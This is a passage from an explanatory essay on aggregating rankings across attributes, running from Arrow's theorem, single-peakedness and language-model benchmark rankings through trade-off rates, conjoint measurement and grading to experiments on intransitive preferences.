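If she counts attributes, L beats K on rent and size, L beats M on commute and size, and M beats K on rent and size, so the order is L, M, K. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of single-peaked rankings, counting always produces a transitive order. To see why, suppose that K had beaten L. Most attributes would then rank K above L, and any attribute that does so must peak at K and rank the flats K, L, M. The same majority would therefore put both K and L above M, so there would be no cycle. The same argument applies if M beats L, and there is also no cycle if L beats both of the others. On a longer list, any cycle would have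 to include a cycle of three, which this rules out.

Black also showed that if the best flat for each attribute is listed in order along the line, the middle one in the list beats every other flat. Here the three peaks are K, L and M, so L wins.

The number of attributes has to be odd because counting could otherwise produce ties. The tenant's original flats are single-peaked along the line A, B, C when ranked by rent and commute alone, but A still ties with both B and C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hervé Moulin's remedy of adding a "phantom" voter whose ranking is fixed in advance and fits the same line. If the phantom ranking is B, A, C, counting gives B, A, C, which differs from both the rent and commute rankings. But someone has to choose the phantom ranking, and it isn't evidence about rents or journeys. If they had chosen A, B, C, the result would have been the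 order by rent.

Of the 216 ways to rank three flats on three attributes without ties, 168 are single-peaked along some line, and only 12 produce a cycle when flats are compared by counting attributes. The other 36 are not single-peaked along any line but still produce no cycle, so single-peakedness is not necessary for counting to work.

Holliday and Kelley object that single-peakedness doesn't solve the practical problem in elections, because no constitution could throw out all the votes whenever they failed a mathematical test. A tenant can switch methods instead, counting attributes if the rankings are single-peaked and using rank sums if they aren't. But her combined method covers every profile, so Arrow's theorem applies to it as a whole. It breaks IIA, because whether beating B on two of the three attributes is enough to put A above B depends on where the third flat comes in the attribute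 rankings.

### Language models as options

Developers and buyers compare AI language models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of tests with recorded scores. These comparisons provide many real profiles, because one model may be more accurate, another faster and a third cheaper.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates, and applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks that use only the ranking on each task. They then examined eleven such benchmarks, which order models by how often they beat the others. For each benchmark, they took the top fifth of the models and used an algorithm to search for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order at the top. On more than half of the benchmarks, some leading model moved at least half the length of the list.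 The changes also tended to be larger where the tasks disagreed more. Because the algorithm looked for the most disruptive additions, these results indicate how large the changes can be, and adding a typical new model would change the order less.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, asked instead when a consistent ranking is possible. Their voters are the metrics, such as accuracy and speed, which makes their study closer to the tenant's problem. Their main data come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, as recorded for 23 language models by the evaluation project HELM. For questions in formal logic, three of the models reproduce the three-flat cycle exactly:

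| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 byte |

Shorter times and answers count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but cycles could still be rare among individual comparisons, because a single cycle was enough to count a subject as cyclic. For each subject, they searched every group of three metrics out of six for a cycle among any three models. Six metrics make 20 groups of three, and 22 models (one of the 23 had results for only a few subjects) make 1,540, so each subject had 30,800 combinations. Even if only one combination in a thousand were cyclic, a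 subject would have about 30 cycles.

In a narrower search, they found reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. They took the 15 most accurate models in each subject and ranked them by average position on accuracy, time and length only, which is equivalent to a rank sum. Then they added one model and checked whether any two of the 15 had changed places. In world history, adding a Llama 2 model moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth place, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it pushed Claude down a place on time but not GPT-3.5. Again, a subject counted if even one of the 105 pairs of models reversed.

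Their other experiment gives an idea of how often counting works. They chose 83 sets of three to nine models, 23 by hand and 60 at random, and combined each set with every group of three to six metrics from a list of six. This makes 42 groups of metrics and 3,486 settings. In 1,426 settings, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. When they broke ties between models at random instead of alphabetically, the average share fell to 30%. Across all combinations of subject and setting, counting metrics gave a transitive ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

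These figures look encouraging, but they depend heavily on the list of metrics. Four of the six are versions of accuracy, and differ only in how much stray text or formatting they tolerate in an answer. The other two are time and length. For groups of three metrics, the results were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Counting is transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
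| Two versions of accuracy, and time or length | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The result in the second row has the same explanation as the case of the tenant who counted rent and deposit separately. Two metrics that nearly always agree will outvote the third, so the result is transitive because it is close to a ranking by accuracy. The metrics measure three different things only in the last row. Random rankings of the same sets of models would be single-peaked 46% of the time, more often than the real ones were. Based on the sizes of the sets, between 80% and 83% of random profiles would have a transitive count, about the same share as in the real data. So when the metrics differed, the real rankings showed no sign of a helpful structure beyond what chance would produce.

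Two other collections of tests support the same conclusion. One compares seven classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, on accuracy, training time and running time. None of its 80 datasets was single-peaked, and counting gave a transitive ranking on 40. The other compares six classifiers on accuracy and two measures of robustness, which are more closely related. Seven of its 63 datasets were single-peaked, and counting gave a transitive ranking on 51.

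Someone choosing a single option doesn't need a full ranking. On 61 of the 80 datasets in the first collection, one classifier beat each of the others, although a cycle among the lower-placed classifiers often prevented a complete ranking. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for such a winner first. If there is none, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. The person choosing can then pick from that group by whatever matters most for the job.

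A rule can produce a consistent ranking that few people would accept. On questions about human ageing, each of the three metrics puts a different model first, but the rankings are single-peaked, so counting how many metrics favour each model in a pair gives a transitive order. That order places GPT-3.5 above a later version of GPT-4, although GPT-3.5 answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and the GPT-4 version answered 85.7%. GPT-3.5 wins by two metrics to one because it was 0.09 seconds faster and its answers were, on average, about 0.01 bytes shorter.

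## Adding information: grades and rates of trade-off

GPT-3.5 came out ahead on human ageing because two tiny leads outweighed one large one. The tenant can avoid such results by deciding how much rent a shorter commute is worth to her. Suppose she counts each minute of commuting as 10 euros of monthly rent. Flat A, at 900 euros and 50 minutes, then costs 900 + 500 = 1,400 euros. Flat B, at 1,000 euros and 20 minutes, costs 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 euros, so she prefers B.

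A new express bus cuts the journey from A to 25 minutes. A's total falls to 900 + 250 = 1,150 euros, which moves it ahead of B. But A is still cheaper and B still has the shorter journey, so their ranking on each attribute is unchanged.

No aggregation rule can reverse the ranking of two flats while their profile stays the same. The tenant's method uses the actual rents and minutes, so Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it, but it meets Arrow's other requirements. Every flat has one total, so the ranking is complete and transitive. A flat that is cheaper and closer always has the lower total, and neither attribute decides every comparison. The method is also menu independent, because A and B keep the same totals whether or not the agent mentions D, which costs 1,550 euros, or E, which costs 1,400.

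Her rate of trade-off is 10 euros a minute, but she needn't know it exactly. Compared with B, the original A saves 100 euros but takes 30 minutes longer, so she prefers B if her rate is above about 3.33 euros a minute. Compared with C (1,200 euros and 30 minutes), A saves 300 euros but takes 20 minutes longer, so she prefers A if her rate is below 15 euros a minute. Every rate between these two gives the order B, A, C.

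### Why measuring each attribute is not enough

Without a rate, the figures for rent and travel are much less useful. If the tenant adds euros to minutes, A totals 950 and B 1,020, so A looks better. If she measures the journeys in seconds instead, A totals 3,900 and B 2,200, so B looks better.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities don't avoid an impossibility unless they can also be compared between people. A similar argument applies to attributes. Suppose each attribute has a cardinal scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, so that changing them on one attribute alone must not change a rule's result. Suppose also that the comparison of two options may depend only on their own numbers. Rents of 900 and 1,000 euros for A and B can be rescaled to 0 and 1, but so can rents of 900 and 5,000 euros. The rule must therefore treat a gap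 of 100 euros and a gap of 4,100 euros alike. It can use only which option is ahead on each attribute, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Rents and minutes have a true zero, which leaves one way to avoid the result. If the tenant multiplies rent by minutes, A scores 45,000 and B 20,000, and their order stays the same if she switches to dollars or seconds. But multiplying commits her to a rate of trade-off between rent and time that she never chose. B ties with a flat at 2,000 euros and 10 minutes, as if saving ten minutes' travel were worth an extra 1,000 euros a month.

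A rule that ignores changes of unit may also ignore real changes. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that the usual framework doesn't separate a real change in people's well-being from a change in the scale. If all the commuting figures fall to a quarter, either the trains have become four times as fast or the unit has changed from one minute to four. Faster trains would put A ahead of B, at 1,025 euros to 1,050, but a change of unit should not affect the ranking.

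The tenant might derive the rate from the flats on offer, by scoring each attribute from 0 for the worst flat to 1 for the best. The rents of A, B and C span 300 euros and their journeys span 30 minutes, which happens to give 10 euros a minute. Then the agent adds a flat that nobody would rent, at 1,200 euros and three hours' travel. The journeys now span 160 minutes, so the rate drops below 2 euros a minute and A moves ahead of B.

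Asking which attribute is "more important" doesn't give her a rate either. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (2005), an introduction to multi-criteria decisions, call this a common but critical mistake. Rent matters more than travel time when she compares 300 euros with one minute, but less when she compares one euro with an hour. She can instead ask herself how much more rent she would pay for a shorter journey. Arrow's doubts about comparing different people's utilities don't apply, since both attributes matter to the same person.

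### Swapping one difference for another

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a technique called *even swaps* that uses such questions. In their example, a consultant compares five offices by commute, the share of clients nearby, services, size and cost. He drops one office because another dominates it, and a second because a rival costs only $50 more a month and is at least as good on everything else. Two of the remaining three are 25 minutes away and the third is 20. He says that having 8 percentage points more of his clients nearby would make up for five extra minutes at the third office. He can then replace that office with an imaginary one that is 25 minutes away and has 78% of his clients nearby instead of 70%. All three commutes are now equal, so he can ignore commuting. After three more swaps, only two offices and two attributes are left, and one office is better on both.

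In each answer, the consultant judges two whole offices to be equally good. This is ordinal information in the economists' sense, since nobody asks him how strong his preferences are. But the technique only picks a winner from a given list, and if another office comes up for rent, he has to answer new questions.

### A scale from a ranking of whole options

*Additive conjoint measurement* uses the same kind of answer to build a scale that also works for new options. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits it to the economist Gerard Debreu (1960) and to Luce and the statistician John Tukey (1964). In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu studied cardinal utility in three settings, including choice among options made up of independent factors. The article *Fundamental Measurement* contrasts Luce and Tukey's work with a view from 1920 that a property can be measured perfectly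 only if there is a physical way to add it. Length can be added by laying two rods end to end, but there is no similar physical way to add a low rent to a short commute.

The aim is to find a number v₁ for each rent and v₂ for each commute such that one flat is at least as good as another exactly when its total v₁ + v₂ is at least as high. Suppose the tenant considers flats that differ only in rent and commute, and takes the step from 1,100 euros to 1,000 as her yardstick. She begins with a flat at 1,000 euros and 60 minutes, and asks what commute would make a flat at 1,100 euros just as good. Then she repeats the question from her last answer:

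1. 1,000 euros and 60 minutes is as good as 1,100 euros and 50 minutes.
2. 1,000 euros and 50 minutes is as good as 1,100 euros and 38 minutes.
3. 1,000 euros and 38 minutes is as good as 1,100 euros and 20 minutes.

Each time, a shorter commute makes up for the same step in rent. The steps from 60 minutes to 50, from 50 to 38 and from 38 to 20 are therefore worth the same to her, and she can give each of them one point. She then measures rent with the step from 60 minutes to 50. Suppose she finds 900 euros and 60 minutes as good as 1,000 and 50, and 800 euros and 60 minutes as good as 900 and 50. Her scales are:

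| Points | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 euros | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000 euros | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 900 euros | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 800 euros | 20 minutes |

A gets 2 + 1 = 3 points and B gets 1 + 3 = 4. She has never compared A with B directly, but if her preferences fit the scale, she prefers B. The figure of 10 euros a minute was a simplification, because on this scale a minute is worth that much between 60 and 50 minutes but only about 5.60 euros between 38 and 20.

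She can choose the unit and the two zeros. Doubling all the points or adding five to every commute score changes no comparison, but she can't double the points for commute alone. Her scales therefore share a unit, as Sen's result requires, and she got it from purely ordinal judgements.

This doesn't make her overall utility cardinal. The totals of 4 and 3 rank B above A but don't measure how much better B is. As Bouyssou and Pirlot point out, taking exponentials turns the sum into a product without changing the ranking of the options.

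The method also doesn't refute Arrow's theorem, because the tenant starts with overall comparisons of flats, most of them imaginary, rather than with attribute rankings. She then works back from those comparisons to the attributes. If she has no idea whether ten minutes are worth 100 euros to her, she can't find out from the method.

In *Can Ordinal Utility Exist?*, the psychologists Kemp and Grace argue that if the attributes are only ordinal and a person makes trade-offs, she can rank options only by dominance, which leaves many pairs unranked. They conclude that ordinal utility is hard to attain unless one can also measure it on an interval (cardinal) scale. They are right that a complete ranking with trade-offs needs more than attribute rankings, but the overall ranking can still be ordinal, as it was for the couple with two children.

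### When no such scale exists

The tenant's preferences have to satisfy several conditions for the method to work. Her ranking of whole flats must be complete and transitive, and each attribute must make a difference to some comparison. Bouyssou and Pirlot set out the others:

- **Independence:** if two flats are the same on some attributes, their order doesn't depend on what those shared values are.
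- **Restricted solvability:** if a flat would be better than x at one rent and worse than x at another, with everything else fixed, some rent makes it exactly as good as x. The same must hold for every other attribute.
- **The Archimedean condition:** a series of equal steps can't go on for ever between two levels of an attribute, so no level is infinitely better than another.
- **The Thomsen condition:** this is needed only with two attributes. If 900 euros and 60 minutes is as good as 1,100 and 38, and 1,000 and 60 is as good as 1,100 and 50, then 900 and 50 must be as good as 1,000 and 38.

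The tenant's answers already imply both premises of the last condition but not its conclusion, so she must be asked about that separately. If she prefers one of those last two flats to the other, no pair of scales can represent her preferences. With three or more attributes the Thomsen condition is unnecessary, because independence is then a stronger condition that applies to pairs of attributes as well as to single ones.

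It is also the condition most likely to fail. Bouyssou and Pirlot mention diners who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so that the order of the wines depends on the dish. Suppose the tenant would work from home three days a week if she had room for a desk. At 45 square metres, she prefers a rent of 1,000 euros and a 20-minute commute to a rent of 900 euros and a 50-minute commute. At 70 square metres, she has room for the desk and would travel less often, so she prefers the lower rent and longer commute. Lower rent, a shorter commute and more room are still always better, but the size of the flat affects how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute. Adding separate scores for rent, commute and size therefore cannot produce this ranking.

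Many decision analysts reply that such failures nearly always come from badly chosen attributes. If she replaces minutes per journey with hours of travel per week, her preferences may well satisfy independence. This is a good reply for the flats, but if we can redefine the attributes after every failure, independence no longer rules anything out.

Solvability fails when an attribute has only a few levels, or when no trade is acceptable. For the wheelchair user who refuses any flat with steps, no rent is low enough to make up for them. Exact matches are also rare in a short list of real flats. An analyst then has to write each preference as an inequality and search by computer for scores that satisfy them all. There may be no such scores, even if independence holds, or there may be many. For example, if the tenant's rate is constant, her order B, A, C shows only that the rate lies between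 3.33 and 15 euros a minute.

The full procedure is hard to carry out even when the conditions hold. It relies on judgments of exact indifference between imaginary options, and an error in the first step affects all the later ones. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, practitioners seem to use it rarely.

### Grades

Many people find it easier to call a rent good than to say how many minutes it is worth. Kemp and Grace report an experiment in which 26 people had to rank 20 artistic photographs shown one at a time. Sixteen of the people first sorted the photographs into grades or categories.

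Suppose the tenant grades the first three flats on one scale, from excellent through very good, good and fair to poor, and then ranks them by the middle of their three grades:

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very good | Poor | Good | Good |
| B | Good | Excellent | Fair | Good |
| C | Poor | Very good | Excellent | Very good |

Each attribute still ranks the flats as it did at the start, when counting attributes produced a cycle. But now C comes first overall, and A and B tie.

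This method, *median grading*, meets all of Arrow's conditions if we reword them for grades, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for an odd number of people. It produces a ranking whatever the grades are, and the ranking is transitive because each flat has one middle grade. If one flat has a higher grade than another on every attribute, its middle grade is higher too. The comparison of two flats depends only on their own grades, which is IIA in its reworded form. No attribute decides the ranking alone, because if X is excellent on rent but poor on commute and size, and Y is the reverse, Y wins.

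This is possible because a list of grades contains more information than a ranking. If one option is good, it ranks above another whether the other is fair or poor, but the grades distinguish the two cases. Grades don't measure differences, since we haven't assumed that the step from fair to good equals the step from good to very good. But they let us compare levels across attributes, because an excellent commute counts as equal in level to an excellent size. In a 2012 interview, Arrow acknowledged that a system in which voters sort candidates into a few classes, such as very good, good and bad, fell outside his theorem.

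*Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017) presents a refined version for elections, called *majority judgment*. It ranks options with the same middle grade by comparing the grades on either side of it. B's other grades are excellent and fair, and A's are very good and poor, so B ranks above A.

Boyer-Kassem applies majority judgment to criteria for scientific theories. He shows that infinitely many rules satisfy eight conditions, including unrestricted domain, transitivity and a version of IIA. One such rule gives each grade a number of points and adds them up. But the numbers are arbitrary, and a single mistaken grade always changes the total. He therefore adds a condition that limits the effect of errors. It applies to pairs of theories where the higher a criterion grades one theory, the lower it grades the other. Only majority judgment satisfies all nine conditions.

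Majority judgment needs weights if some criteria matter more than others, and the weights can determine which option wins. In Boyer-Kassem's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades two theories on three criteria. Ptolemy's theory gets two goods and a fair, and Copernicus's gets a very good, a good and a bad. Ptolemy's theory wins with equal weights, but Copernicus's wins if simplicity counts double.

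Ranking by the middle grade also has a weakness for the tenant. C would stay first even at 5,000 euros a month, because its rent already has the lowest grade. Averaging points can give surprising results too, as *The Paradox of Grading Systems* shows. When there are more than two grades, the option with the best average may lose to another that gets the higher grade from more graders.

### Grades with different thresholds

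Morreau raises a more basic objection in *Grading in Groups* (2016). Jack and Jill each take two tests, marked by different teachers. Jack gets two Bs, and Jill gets a B and a D. The first teacher gives a B for anything from 60%, while the second requires 85% for a B and may give a D for scores up to 65%. Jill could therefore have scored 89% on the first test and 64% on the second, and Jack 63% and 88%. Her average would then be one point higher than his, although her grades are worse.

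Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if its results are certain to agree with the result of combining the graders' underlying estimates of merit directly. He gives an example of a sound rule for two graders who are known to share the same thresholds. Then he considers the opposite extreme, where each grader might have any thresholds at all. Any two lists of grades that rank the items the same way are then compatible with exactly the same underlying estimates, so the grades are no more informative than rankings. He proves from Arrow's theorem that no rule for three or more items can then be sound and also satisfy unrestricted domain, completeness, dominance and the ban on a dictator. (This assumes that the way of combining the underlying estimates satisfies IIA.)

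He notes a resemblance to Sen's result, in which the extra information is lost because it can't be compared between people. Here it is lost because of uncertainty about what people mean by their words. This uncertainty is easier to reduce than the lack of comparability, because graders can agree on definitions and practise on examples, although it is hard to imagine a whole electorate doing so.

The tenant awards all the grades herself, so she knows that 1,000 euros is good and 900 very good. But she still has to decide where to draw the lines between grades. Suppose she becomes more generous and calls 900 euros excellent and 1,000 very good, while 1,200 remains poor. The order by rent is the same, but B's middle grade rises to very good. B now ties with C, and majority judgment puts B first because its lowest grade is fair and C's is poor.

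Her thresholds therefore play much the same role as her rate of trade-off. The result is meaningful if she values a "good" rent as much as a "good" commute. Otherwise, her choice of words has determined the winner. Morreau's objection applies in full if one friend grades the flats for noise and another for light, and neither tells her what they mean by "good".

### Information about indifference

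Economists have also tried to add information without using grades or comparable utilities, by weakening IIA. The social ranking of two options may then depend on how each person ranks them and on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this *weak independence* and reports that Marc Fleurbaey, who recommends it, attributes it to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner.

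How much of this information does a rule need? Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2003), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, studied the division of goods among people who each care only about their own bundle. They required the rule to respect unanimous preferences and compared several kinds of extra information:

| What the rule may use besides each person's order of the two allocations | Result |
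|---|---|
| Each person's rate of exchange between goods at the two bundles | Dictatorship |
| The parts of the indifference curves near the two bundles | A rule without a dictator exists, but none treats people equally |
| The parts of the curves within the total resources that the two allocations need | Dictatorship |
| One point on each curve, where it crosses a fixed line | A rule that treats people equally exists |

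To illustrate the last kind, suppose the fixed line consists of baskets with equal numbers of apples and oranges. Ann has 10 apples and 2 oranges, which she finds as good as 5 of each. Bob has 3 apples and 11 oranges, which he finds as good as 7 of each. The rule ranks allocations by the lower of the two figures, which here is 5. Suppose that both figures become 6 if Bob gives Ann one apple and one orange. The rule then ranks the new allocation above the old one. Now suppose instead that Ann likes apples more, and that her figure is 8 before the gift and 9 after it. The lower figure is now Bob's, which falls from 7 to 6, so the rule ranks the new allocation below the old one. In both cases Ann prefers the new allocation and Bob prefers the old one, so Arrow's IIA would require the same ranking.

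This doesn't carry over directly to attributes. Ann has an indifference curve because she can weigh apples against oranges, but ranking flats by rent involves no such trade-off. Only flats that also cost 900 euros tie with A on rent. If no two flats on a list tie on any attribute, the rule can use no new information under weak independence, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

The tenant does have indifference curves, and one point on each is enough to rank flats by rent and commute. For each flat on her list, she can ask what rent would make a flat with a 30-minute commute equally good. If she values a minute of commuting at 10 euros, A is as good as a 30-minute flat at 1,100 euros, and B is as good as one at 900. C already has a 30-minute commute and costs 1,200. The order is again B, A, C. She would get the same order with a reference commute of 20 or 40 minutes, as long as her preferences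 are transitive and she can always name a matching rent. Ann and Bob's result, however, may depend on which line Fleurbaey and colleagues draw, because the rule has to combine two people's curves.

Knowing her rate only at the two flats may not be enough either. Suppose a minute is worth 10 euros to her near 50 minutes and about 5.60 near 20, and B costs 200 euros more than A instead of 100. The 30 minutes she saves with B are worth 300 euros at the first rate, so she should take B, but only about 170 at the second, so she should take A. To choose, she also has to know what the minutes between 20 and 50 are worth.

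## What experiments show about choices over several attributes

Anyone who always chose by counting attributes would go round in circles whenever the attributes disagreed as they did for the tenant's first three flats. May tested this on 62 college students in the early 1950s. As Moscati describes the experiment, the students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners ranked as follows, best first:

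- by intelligence: x, y, z
- by looks: y, z, x
- by wealth: z, x, y

The students compared the pairs at different times, never saw all three partners together, and could not call two of them equal. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose x over y, y over z and z over x, and none produced the opposite cycle. May concluded that these students were choosing the partner who was better on more attributes. A student who uses this rule on every pair will always produce this cycle, so the other 45 did not use it on every pair.

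Random choice by indifferent students is a poor explanation for May's cycles, though some economists blamed them on the fact that students couldn't say they were indifferent. If every student had tossed a coin for each choice, one in eight, or about eight students, would have produced the cycle May found, and about as many would have produced the opposite one, but all 17 cycles ran in the same direction.

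A different kind of chance fits better. Suppose each student considered only one attribute for each pair, picked at random. Since x beats y on two of the three attributes, the student would choose x two times in three, and likewise y over z and z over x. The chance of May's cycle would then be (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, which is about 18 of the 62 students. The opposite cycle would have a chance of 1 in 27, or about two students. Each choice would have followed a transitive ranking on one attribute, without the student counting how many attributes favored each option. May's students saw each pair only once, so his results can't distinguish this explanation from his own.

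The economist Gordon Tullock objected that the students could have ranked all three partners if they had considered them together. They probably could have, but their choices would still have been inconsistent. Suppose a student with May's cycle picks x when all three are available. When only x and z are available, she picks z, which violates condition α. Picking y or z from the three leads to the same kind of violation, because each partner loses to one of the others.

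### Do people repeat their cycles?

In 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13. Moscati reports that Rose found 341 cycles, and that only three students had none. Two months later the same students produced 336 cycles, but more than 90% of the original cycles had disappeared. Those that recurred involved crimes the students had rated as nearly equal. Rose attributed nearly all the cycles to carelessness and random error.

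Rose's figures are less dramatic than they look. Thirteen crimes form 286 groups of three, which makes more than 21,000 groups across the 74 students. If each of Rose's cycles involved three crimes, fewer than 2% of these groups were cyclic. His result shows that a single cycle may mean very little. But he did not choose the crimes to make several attributes conflict, as they did for May's students, so his result does not test what people do in that situation.

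Andreas Papandreou, later prime minister of Greece, presented an experiment at the same 1952 conference session as May. His 18 students chose between bundles such as three basketball tickets and one concert ticket, two of each, or one and three. In 87% of 810 cases he could not reject a probabilistic version of transitivity. But the experiment could not show whether counting attributes leads to cycles. With only two kinds of ticket, each bundle has more of one kind and fewer of the other, so someone who counts the attributes on which each bundle is better always finds a tie.

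### Small differences that add up

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for cycles with a different cause. Suppose the tenant thinks commute matters most but doesn't trust the timetable to within ten minutes. If two flats differ by more than ten minutes, she takes the closer one. Otherwise she takes the cheaper one. She then looks at three flats:

| Flat | Rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
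| U | 900 euros | 40 minutes |
| V | 1,000 euros | 30 minutes |
| W | 1,100 euros | 20 minutes |

She prefers U to V and V to W, because in each pair the travel times differ by only ten minutes and the first flat is cheaper. But she prefers W to U, because a difference of 20 minutes is too big to ignore. Psychologists call this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

The flats differ on only two attributes, and in each of the three pairs one flat has the lower rent and the other the shorter commute. Someone who noticed only which flat was better on each attribute would have no reason to treat the three pairs differently. The cycle arises because the tenant also considers how large the differences are. So stable cycles of this kind, if people have them, are not evidence that people choose by attribute rankings.

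Tversky used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so e offered an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed each gamble on a card that gave the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates, then kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize when they chose between neighbouring gambles but preferred e to a.

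Over five weeks these eight chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85% of the time. Tversky counted an option as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By that standard six of the eight had cycles, and for five of them the cycles were statistically significant. One student explained that he chose the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the better chance when they were not. When Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

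Cycles were less common when the chances of winning were further apart. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to another 36 students, whom he had not screened. Thirteen met his criterion for a cycle with the original set, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

### Changing one's mind

People can also produce such figures without ever being intransitive. Suppose the tenant thinks about rent, commute and size a third of the time each, and always ranks her first three flats by whichever is on her mind. If she is asked often enough, she will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A about two times in three each. This is Condorcet's paradox, with her changing priorities in place of voters. By Tversky's standard her preferences form a cycle, although her ranking is transitive at every moment.

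Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober made this argument in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) and proposed a test that allows for changes of mind. A transitive ranking contains at least one and at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so however often the tenant switches between such rankings, the three proportions must add up to at least 1 and at most 2. Hers add up to exactly 2, so her changing moods can explain them.

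For the Harvard student just described, the rates of choosing a over c (70%), c over e (60%) and e over a (85%) add up to 2.15. That is above the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to all eight of Tversky's students, only one exceeded the limit by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened people and prizes raised to 2007 values. One person failed the test, both on these gambles and on a second set of money gambles. Nobody failed on gambles for things like coffees and film rentals. In 107 sets of group data from earlier studies, including May's, they found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

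This was a strong reply to Tversky, but the test can miss real cycles. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person whose choices form one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and a transitive ranking the rest of the time. The choice proportions for the three pairs are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which pass the test easily even though the person is intransitive most of the time. Detecting these cycles requires looking at the person's choices on all three pairs in the same sitting.

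### Counting colours

Birnbaum's own experiment did this, and it comes closer than Tversky's to a test of counting attributes. A marble comes out of an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue, and its colour determines the prize. Here is one of his four sets of gambles:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

If we treat the colours as attributes, the gambles rank Z, X, Y on red; X, Y, Z on white; and Y, Z, X on blue. The tenant's flats had the same pattern. Someone who picks the gamble that pays more on most colours will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

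The gambles came from *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), in which Butler and Pogrebna tested 100 people on eleven such sets. Birnbaum reanalysed their results and estimated that 11% of the preference patterns were the cycle that counting predicts and about 18% were the opposite cycle. A group study like this can't show whether a few people cycle all the time or many people cycle occasionally.

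So he gave each of 22 students every choice twice in each of 30 sessions. He left out two more who seemed to answer at random. He treated different answers to the same question within a session as an error, which let him estimate each person's error rate. For example, if a person's two answers disagree 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A cycle that someone repeatedly reproduces within the same session is then hard to dismiss as an error.

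For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern was transitive. Seven had significant cycles at least part of the time, but only three had the cycle that counting predicts. One of the three followed it almost throughout. Another followed it on two of the four sets of gambles and had a transitive order on the others. The third was mostly transitive at first, then switched to counting and followed it without exception for the last eight sessions. This student would have passed Regenwetter's test on all four sets.

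The other four students had the opposite cycle some of the time. Counting can't explain this cycle, which can arise instead if people give large differences more than proportionate weight, as they might if they expected to regret missing a big prize. Overall, Birnbaum estimated that 9% of the true preference patterns were the counting cycle and 5% were its opposite.

Cycles were even rarer when more people saw Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, presented them to 417 students, with the chances of winning shown as numbers. In choices between gambles a, c and e, only five students twice gave the answers that Tversky's rule predicts, five twice gave the opposite cycle, and 220 twice ranked the gambles by the chance of winning. Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated that about 5% of the students were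 truly intransitive. Among 327 students who saw prizes a hundred times as large, the estimate was about 1%. Cycles were slightly more common among other participants, who saw pie charts without numbers, but still rare.

On this evidence, stable cycles exist but are rare. They make up a few per cent of answers to Tversky's gambles, and in Birnbaum's study one student in 22 counted colours nearly all the time. A much larger share, seven in 22, showed some cycling, but most of them cycled only now and then, and researchers had designed the gambles to produce cycles.

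### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, think that real cycles are more common than this. They argue that because people are slower and make more mistakes when choosing between things they like about equally, a cycle caused by mistakes should include at least one slow choice. They looked at two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people chose between the same gambles many times. In one, 54% of the cycles consisted entirely of fast choices, and in the other, 90% did.

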